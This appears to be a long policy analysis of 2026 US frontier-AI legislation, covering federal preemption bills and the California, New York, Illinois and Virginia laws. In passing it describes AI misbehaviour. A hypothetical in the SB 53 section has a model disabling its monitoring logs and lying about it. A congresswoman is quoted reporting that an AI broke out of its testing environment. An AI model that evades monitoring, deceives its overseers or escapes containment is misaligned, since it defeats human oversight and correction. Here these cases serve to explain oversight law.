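Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported the 2025 moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before finding Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trahan wrote that she was moved by Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. On 4 June they released a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), with the backing of two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

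The 269-page draft covers subjects ranging from school lessons on AI to notice of mass layoffs. Its safety provisions borrow heavily from the state frontier laws. The largest developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and hire auditors licensed by the federal government. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

In exchange, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Development means what a developer does before releasing a model, including setting its training goals, training it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws and regulate what happens from release onward. State attorneys general could also sue companies under the new federal rules.

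According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office named some of the laws the draft would preempt, including a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarks. The office said the frontier laws would be "federalized", but the draft does not distinguish that from preemption.

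Bullock thinks the list would be longer. No existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have little to guide them, and he expects them to look at what a law does more than at its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court considered whether California could ban the sale of certain pork when a federal law kept states from regulating slaughterhouses. California argued that it was regulating sales, but the Court struck down the ban because it worked as "a command to slaughterhouses".

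The same reasoning could defeat a state law on chatbots for children. If a company could comply only by retraining its model, a judge might conclude that the law regulates development, even if the state says it regulates only the finished product. Bullock is unsure what would happen to such laws, including Idaho's. He is nearly certain that the draft would displace Colorado's SB 26-189 and parts of a Texas law that forbids developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Texas could still prosecute people under its general criminal laws.

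The definition of a developer adds to the uncertainty because it includes anyone who fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further for a particular purpose). A bank that fine-tuned a model to assess loans would become a developer. It could then argue that a state is regulating development when it requires the bank to test the model for bias before using it.

The three-year limit made the draft easier for states to accept than the ten-year moratorium. The auditing requirement and the ban on state laws would expire together, giving both sides a reason to renegotiate. But Bullock was most concerned about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 through 2029, when he expects the risks of advanced AI to grow. He judged the draft harmful overall unless its preemption was narrowed.

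### The FRONTIER Act

They did narrow it. On 23 July the same six members introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which keeps the earlier draft's safety provisions in revised form and leaves out most of the rest. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its requirements increase with the size of the developer:

- Every developer of such a model must publish a report on its abilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
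- A large developer must also publish a safety plan and pay for an independent audit every year. The category covers companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also have a licensed outside organization continually assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

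A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the assessors. This is hard to reconcile with the White House framework, which opposed new rulemaking bodies.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary order a company to stop developing, releasing or even internally using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final one would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. The company could demand a hearing and then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully ignored one could go to prison for up to ten years.

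No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. The sponsors may have had a recent example in mind. On 12 June the administration had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its model Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock considers the legal basis for that decision questionable. Trahan later called the government's existing approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

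The ban covers state laws on incident reports, developers' disclosures about catastrophic risks, and outside audits of how developers manage those risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The bill expressly preserves general laws, laws that protect minors from harmful uses of AI, rules for the companies and people who use AI, and a state's control over its own systems.

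California's law on training-data summaries would probably survive the FRONTIER Act because it isn't about catastrophic risk, and so would most of Colorado's SB 26-189. The act would be more likely than the June draft to override New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, because it explicitly bars states from regulating incident reporting. Under the June draft, New York could have argued that an incident after a model's release had nothing to do with development.

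However, the narrower ban would be permanent. A state that found the federal audits were missing a serious problem could not require better ones unless Congress changed the law.

The bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on the three subjects without defining "new". New York could argue that its 2025 law is not new. The sponsors' summary and the bill's use of the word "enforce" weigh against that argument, but an amendment could easily remove the doubt.

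Another gap is that the federal duty to report incidents applies only to companies above the computing threshold, while the ban on state reporting rules protects anyone who builds an AI model. Read literally, the ban would stop a state from requiring a company just below the threshold to report the theft of its model, even though no federal rule would require a report. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the gap would grow if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

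The bill may leave states more power to require safeguards than to require documents about safety. A state could not ask a developer for a safety plan, but none of the three subjects in the bill's ban clearly covers a law against releasing a model without reasonable safeguards. Such a law would be far more demanding than anything in SB 53. A company would argue that the bill protects state rules on the use of AI only if they place no duties on the training or release of models. But that condition limits an exemption and doesn't extend the ban, so the state would have a reasonable case, though Congress probably didn't intend this result.

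### The Senate draft

Senate negotiators were considering a federal duty of that kind in a bill that would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes terms that Reuters learned from Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court.

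Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. They had published no text of the bill by mid-September, so how far it would preempt state laws was unknown. They still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess to focus on child safety, and said in September that he might hold one later.

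A duty of care is broader than a duty to publish a plan. A company can obey a disclosure law by publishing a poor plan, but it would violate a duty of care if it ignored an obvious danger. Cruz took part in the talks even though he had promoted the moratorium a year earlier.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Duration | Main federal duties | Could states be stricter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
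| White House framework, March | Laws that regulate AI development, unduly burden AI use, or penalize developers for other people's crimes | No limit given | Age checks and safety features for minors | Not on those subjects |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Laws specifically regulating AI development | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors | Only through general laws or rules for AI after its release |
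| FRONTIER Act, July | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Permanent | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, emergency orders | Yes, outside those three subjects |
| Senate draft, September | State AI laws, extent unknown | Unknown | Duty of care; the government could block a release | Unknown |

### Who supports and opposes the bills

Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Labor groups opposed it even though it would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor.

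The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock found this unfair because nobody in Congress had proposed a stronger framework for the most advanced models. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House, by contrast, had been skeptical of any bill that put strict requirements on companies.

Safety groups objected mainly to the draft's preemption of state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake" and that the draft turned a floor into "a federal ceiling". His group bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to change course. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as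 it preempts".

Steinhauser's test is sensible. The June draft failed it because it had no chatbot rules for children to replace the state rules it put in doubt. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to passing, because it replaces state rules on three subjects with federal ones.

Bullock also gives a good reason to prefer federal rules on these subjects. Illinois requires audits, but companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set standards for them and revoke the licenses of those who ignored problems. Few states have the staff to do this for companies based elsewhere. But the argument depends on the Commerce Department doing the job well, and Bullock notes that Secretary Howard Lutnick has shown little interest in AI safety. A federal floor would protect against that risk, since states could keep their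 own requirements while it became clear whether the federal system worked.

The changes won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, had been concerned about the first draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, citing its narrower preemption and its auditing provisions. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still opposed the preemption and complained that employees had no way to report violations. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, though, because they are not among the bill's three subjects.

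The sponsors presented the bill as a compromise. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called it "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could pass in the current Congress. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). She argued that companies should not be able to keep such incidents private.

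On 24 September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. They asked for federal rules that would keep AI development at "an intentional pace" and build in safety and transparency, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. They also asked Congress to leave state AI laws in place and let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules.

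The FRONTIER Act partly meets the last request. State attorneys general could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the states' lawsuits on hold. An attorney general who doubted the Justice Department's commitment would worry that it might file a weak case and settle for a small penalty.

Fewer attorneys general signed this letter than either of the 2025 letters against a moratorium, but that is weak evidence that support for state laws has fallen. The new letter also asked Congress to regulate the AI industry, which Republicans who want Congress to leave state laws alone may not support.

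### What the midterm elections change

By early September the FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and part of it also needed review by the science committee. Trahan urged the Energy and Commerce Committee to take it up. She released revisions on 19 November, just over two weeks after the midterm elections. An outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, appeared the same day.

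Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The fastest way to pass preemption before then would be to attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass, as Republican leaders tried to do with the defense bill in 2025.

Democrats take control of Congress in January and will then choose committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Cruz and Brett Guthrie, who both backed the moratorium, will lose the chairs of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A moratorium that imposes no federal duties now has almost no chance of passing.

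Democrats will need Republican votes to get a bill through the Senate. Trump can then veto it, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats who want federal safety rules for advanced AI therefore have to offer something in return, most obviously preemption of state AI laws.

They will be in a stronger position to limit it. If the talks fail, state laws stay in force and states can pass more of them. Many Democrats would accept that outcome, but AI companies have spent two years trying to avoid it. Companies that want a single national rule now have more reason to accept a strict one.

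## California's SB 53 and the frontier laws of New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 makes developers of the most capable AI models publish how they manage the risk of catastrophe. It was an obvious target for Trump's order because it compels companies to disclose information and affects models used nationwide. But New York and Illinois enacted close copies after he signed the order, and neither of the Justice Department's known filings in cases about state AI laws concerns SB 53.

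### Whom SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train one. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

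The revenue test exempts young start-ups from most of the requirements, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and doesn't sell anything yet.

The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law therefore does not cover biased hiring software or deepfakes of political candidates.

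### Releasing a model

A company with $2 billion in revenue that wants to release a new frontier model in March 2027 must already have a safety framework on its website. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) from theft. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally, and the company must review it at least once a year.

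A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a model. The report must give basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with new models.

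SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework. If the company promised outside testing before every release and then skipped it, the state could sue. But the company doesn't need California's permission to release the model, and the law sets no maximum level of risk.

The company could avoid this by changing the promise first. After a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. The wording seems to let a company racing a competitor weaken its framework, release the model the next day and explain the change a month later. The company would still suffer some embarrassment, and the law bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban is probably the law's most useful addition to the voluntary documents, which companies could previously write with less fear of a lawsuit.

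A developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

### When something goes wrong

In May, the company's engineers discover that the model has been disabling the logs they use to monitor it and lying about having done so. If this happened during ordinary work and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, the company has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, even if nobody was hurt. If the model did it in a test designed to provoke such behavior, the company doesn't have to report it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

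The other reportable incidents all involve actual harm. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. SB 53 would not require a report if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights but hadn't yet used them to hurt anyone. This is a serious gap, because authorities could do more about a stolen model before someone used it than afterward.

SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. Frontier developers may not punish them for reporting, with reasonable cause, a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An employee who sues must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to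 anyone who uses it.

The protection doesn't extend to, say, an accountant who overhears something alarming, though California's general whistleblower law may.

Only the state attorney general can seek penalties for violating the disclosure and reporting duties. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to publish its report would break the law without facing this fine.

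### The 10²⁶ threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of these models advanced the frontier of what AI can do, but a law meant for such models doesn't treat them as frontier models because they used too little compute in training.

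SB 53's threshold covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes by the developer, so a company can't stay below it by dividing the work into stages. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the Claude models still fall outside the law because Anthropic's figure already includes the later stages.

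The text doesn't mention computation that a developer uses on one model to produce training material for another. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. A company could argue that only the smaller model's training counts, even if that model gained much of its ability from the larger one.

Anthropic is still covered if it has trained even one model above the threshold. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement is consistent with the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded it. Anthropic would then need a safety framework, but it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold or report an incident involving one. But the whistleblower rules cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, so an employee could still report a smaller Claude model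 that seemed dangerous.

Two equally capable models could therefore be subject to different duties only because one company trained its model less efficiently. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar criticism, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they relied only on this threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

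Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would be an improvement, and the revenue test would still exempt small companies from most of the duties. The lower threshold would also cover some older models that are no longer especially capable, but the extra paperwork for those would be modest. If training keeps getting more efficient, 10²⁵ will become outdated too. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would last longer, but a company couldn't be sure whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model.

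California's legislators expected to revisit the definition, so they required the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update it. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered. This is hard under the current threshold because most AI companies keep their computing figures secret. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to change the threshold.

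### How the order applies to SB 53

SB 53 was a natural candidate for the Commerce Department's list because nearly all of its provisions require disclosure. The law also has national reach, since no clause limits it to models developed or offered in California. The leaked draft of the order had named it.

The administration also has good reasons to leave SB 53 alone. The law doesn't require developers to change a model's answers, so the order's objection to laws that alter "truthful outputs" doesn't apply. Its duties are light for companies that already publish safety frameworks, and the legislature found that the major developers did. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's if the federal standard is at least as strict.

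Anthropic was among SB 53's supporters, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Federal lawyers would have trouble portraying SB 53 as ruinous when a company it regulates supported it. But Anthropic's support may not matter much to Trump, because he is hostile to the company.

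The Justice Department and the FTC have concentrated on other states' laws. The bigger threat to SB 53 is the FRONTIER Act in Congress.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly California enforces the law because incident reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services is due to start producing anonymized summaries of them in 2027, and the attorney general must start issuing similar reports on whistleblower complaints that year.

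### What the First Amendment allows

A company challenging SB 53 would probably argue first that it violates the First Amendment. Courts give a state the most leeway when it requires a business to disclose facts about its own product. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline a lawyer who had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. Under that decision, a state can require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures if they are reasonably related to a purpose such as preventing deception and aren't unduly burdensome.

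Other rules on commercial speech usually face intermediate scrutiny. The state must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and doesn't go much further than it needs to. If the speech isn't commercial, a court will often apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, so the choice of test often decides the case.

The basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's release date, should easily pass the lenient test. The risk assessments are more vulnerable. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California requirement that online businesses report how their services could harm children, reasoning that the state was making companies give opinions about contested harms. A developer's estimate of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon is also partly an opinion.

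California could reply that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own methods and describe its own conclusions. The children's law pressed companies to restrict what users could see, whereas SB 53 doesn't require developers to remove lawful content. Incident reports are easier to defend than public risk assessments because developers submit them confidentially to a state agency, much as companies in other industries report accidents to their regulators.

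### xAI's suit over training data

The nearest test so far concerns a different California law, AB 2013. Since January 2026, it has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data. xAI sued in late 2025 under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Its Fifth Amendment claim was that the state was forcing it to give up trade secrets.

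Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide which AI model to use (ruling excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the strict scrutiny xAI had wanted, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. He also found that, although datasets might contain trade secrets in principle, xAI had described its own too generally for him to protect them.

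This was a narrow win for California. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood (quoted in MLex, 2026). He thought he had too little information at that stage to conclude more.

The ruling on AB 2013 only partly helps SB 53. If a description of training data is commercial speech, a description of a model's safety testing probably is too, since customers have even more reason to care about it. But SB 53 also requires companies to describe what might happen, while AB 2013 covers only what they did. SB 53 is safer than AB 2013 on trade secrets because it allows redactions.

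xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. On 22 July the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief argued that transparency laws help people make informed decisions about AI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed the same day with 28 scholars and civil society groups, also supported California. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, had pointed out in January that the suit's constitutional arguments were worth following even though AB 2013 is a modest law. A broad win for xAI could endanger SB 53's public reports. It wouldn't bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits.

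### New York signs after the order

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after Trump signed his order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described this as part of a growing conflict between state and federal AI policy.

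Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She wrote in a memo that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments bring the act close to SB 53. Legislators finished passing them on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

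New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that used over 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computation, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. New York replaced these thresholds with California's definitions. It also dropped a rule against releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a large concession because the rule would have let the state judge a company's decision to release a model as well as its paperwork.

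New York is still stricter than California in a few respects. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Large developers must also file a statement every two years naming their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of running the program. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing this statement. Unlike SB 53, the act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, which makes it slightly easier to defend against the claim that New York regulates the whole country.

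### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois went further in 2026. Its Senate approved SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May and its House by 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Requires Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Labs*, which cites NBC News. Many Republicans must therefore have voted for a kind of law that Trump had told his officials to fight. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it in Chicago on 6 July.

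The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds and definitions as the other two laws. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must report any material failure to comply. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

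NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors check only whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer could get a clean report by following a weak framework, while one with an ambitious framework could fail, which gives companies some reason to promise less. Still, an auditor can find broken promises that the public would otherwise never hear about, and neither California nor New York requires anyone outside the company to look for them.

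Illinois also defers the most to future federal regulation. It must accept an equivalent federal standard in place of its whole act, as long as the standard also requires independent audits, while California and New York may accept a federal standard only in place of their incident-reporting rules.

### Is this still a patchwork?

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
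| Developers with most duties | Over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Regular filing on ownership and contacts | No | Every two years | Every year |
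| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Law firms disagree about whether these laws amount to a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois has added to the patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws substantially harmonized and, in practice, a national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) also says the states have created essentially a national framework.

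The second view is more accurate for now. A developer can write one framework and one transparency report for all three states. If it reports an incident to each state within 72 hours, it also meets California's deadline. Illinois requires it to pay for an audit, but no other state forbids the audit or requires a conflicting one. The remaining patchwork is mostly a few extra forms and fees for companies with over $500 million in revenue. Start-ups, which the order presents as the main victims of differing state laws, are largely exempt.

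The laws may diverge, however. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act, so it could add requirements without a new vote by the legislature. California could lower its computing threshold while the other states kept theirs, and many Claude models would then need a transparency report under California law only. This would cost the developer little more than if all three states had lowered their thresholds, because it would post the same report on the same public website.

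The convergence of the three states' laws does less to answer the complaint that a few states are making rules for everyone. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that legislators put the three states' share of the American AI market at about 40 percent, and few leading developers could afford to leave it. Most people elsewhere lose nothing when Illinois requires an audit, and the audit may make them safer. But as the three laws become more alike, they increasingly resemble a national policy that Congress never passed.

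## Virginia's AI bills

Virginia's legislature postponed, weakened or killed most of its main AI bills in 2026, and several legislators blamed Trump's threat to withhold broadband money. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office, so loyalty to Trump doesn't explain these outcomes. But some of the bills had other problems, including their cost.

### Youngkin's veto

Virginia nearly enacted a broad AI law before the order. The legislature approved HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, on 20 February 2025, but the governor vetoed it. According to IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*, developers would have had to try to prevent algorithmic discrimination and disclose the risks and limits of systems used for important decisions about education, jobs, finance, health care and legal services. Deployers would have had to have a risk-management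 plan or follow an industry-supported framework. Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination* notes that people saw the bill as friendlier to business than Colorado's 2024 law.

Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025, more than eight months before Trump signed the order. In *Governor's Veto*, Youngkin called the bill's framework "burdensome" and pointed to the safeguards he had already set for state agencies. Mondaq's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* summarizes his other reasons: nearly $30 million in compliance costs for developers, the burden on small firms without large legal departments, and rules too rigid for a fast-changing industry. Youngkin raised these objections without any federal threat, and Trump later made similar ones.

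Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded him in January 2026.

### The bills of 2026

The 2026 session ended on 14 March. The table lists the main AI bills, based on the legislature's records and *General Assembly “Hot Topic” Bills* (2026), a summary by the law firm Williams Mullen. House and Senate bills on the same subject share a row where the legislature treated them as related. Tabling a bill normally kills it, while postponing one keeps it available for the next session.

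| Bill | Lead sponsor | Main purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 635 | Michelle Maldonado (D) | Ban companion chatbots capable of certain harmful behavior | House committee postponed it to 2027 |
| HB 758 | Chris Runion (R) | Restrict chatbots for minors | House subcommittee tabled it, 7–3 |
| SB 796 | Tara Durant (R) | Restrict chatbots for minors | Senate passed it, 39–1; House committee postponed it to 2027 |
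| HB 797, SB 384 | Cliff Hayes (D), Angelia Williams Graves (D) | License organizations that verify AI safety | Became a study; signed |
| SB 586 | Saddam Salim (D) | Make health insurers disclose how they use AI, and stop them from relying on it alone | House committee postponed it to 2027 |
| HB 668, SB 269 | Maldonado (D), Barbara Favola (D) | Regulate AI in mental health care | House subcommittee tabled the first, 6–4; Senate passed the second, 39–0, and a House committee postponed it to 2027 |
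| HB 713, SB 365 | Josh Thomas (D), Stella Pekarsky (D) | Make developers disclose information about their models | Failed |
| HB 1294 | Nadarius Clark (D) | Make police disclose AI used in investigations | Failed |
| HB 1186, SB 394 | Sam Rasoul (D), Pekarsky (D) | Set rules for AI in schools | Narrowed; signed |

These bills were all narrower than HB 2094. SB 586 came closest to HB 2094's subject, since insurers' decisions about claims can determine whether patients get treatment. None of the bills copied California's SB 53, although HB 797 would have gone further than SB 53 in creating a system of outside checks.

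### Three tests for an AI bill

Many of the bills had to get through the House Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee. Hayes, its chair, had spent 30 years in technology management. According to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026), he required that an AI bill not conflict with the state's consumer data protection law, cost the state a significant amount, or clash with Trump's order.

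The third test required guesswork, because the Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous laws. Hayes and others assessed each bill's risk themselves, and the governor's office took part. A spokesperson for Spanberger told VPM News that her office was working with sponsors to account for federal actions, "particularly those that risk federal broadband infrastructure funding".

One of the bills dropped was Hayes's own, which targeted bots that buy up concert tickets. He told a Radio IQ reporter that he asked for it to be withdrawn because the group had flagged it, according to WHRO's *Trump order looms as Virginia legislators consider regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). That was very cautious, since Congress itself had restricted ticket bots in 2016 and such a law has little to do with Trump's complaints about AI models.

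Hayes's figure for the money at stake rose from $300 million on 20 February to over $800 million three days later, and to $1.48 billion by May in Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026). The last figure is roughly Virginia's entire BEAD allocation, but the order threatens only the non-deployment funds. Even $800 million would be more than half the allocation, so he had reason to worry without exaggerating.

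The timing also made the threat more effective. Commerce's deadline for the list fell three days before the session ended, and legislators had to decide on most bills before Commerce missed it.

### How a licensing bill became a study

Hayes filed the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) on 13 January. The bill would have let the state's information technology agency license independent organizations to check AI systems for risks of injury and property damage. An applicant would have had to define an acceptable level for each risk, explain how it would measure the risk, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. Once licensed, it could have verified a company's system and withdrawn that verification if the company stopped meeting the requirements.

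The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed what it called a "mandatory" verification regime that would add complexity without clear evidence of better safety. But the bill did not require any company to seek verification, and a later draft from the House Appropriations Committee made this explicit.

On 26 January the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost $1 million to start up and another $860,000 in the first year. Hayes's committee approved it anyway on 2 February, by 18 votes to 4, and sent it to Appropriations, which backed it 22 to 0. The full House passed it 79 to 19 on 16 February, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*.

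On 25 February the Senate's technology committee replaced the licensing system with a study by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a legislative research body that Hayes also chairs. The Senate passed the amended bill 40 to 0 on 9 March, and the House accepted it the next day, 84 to 14.

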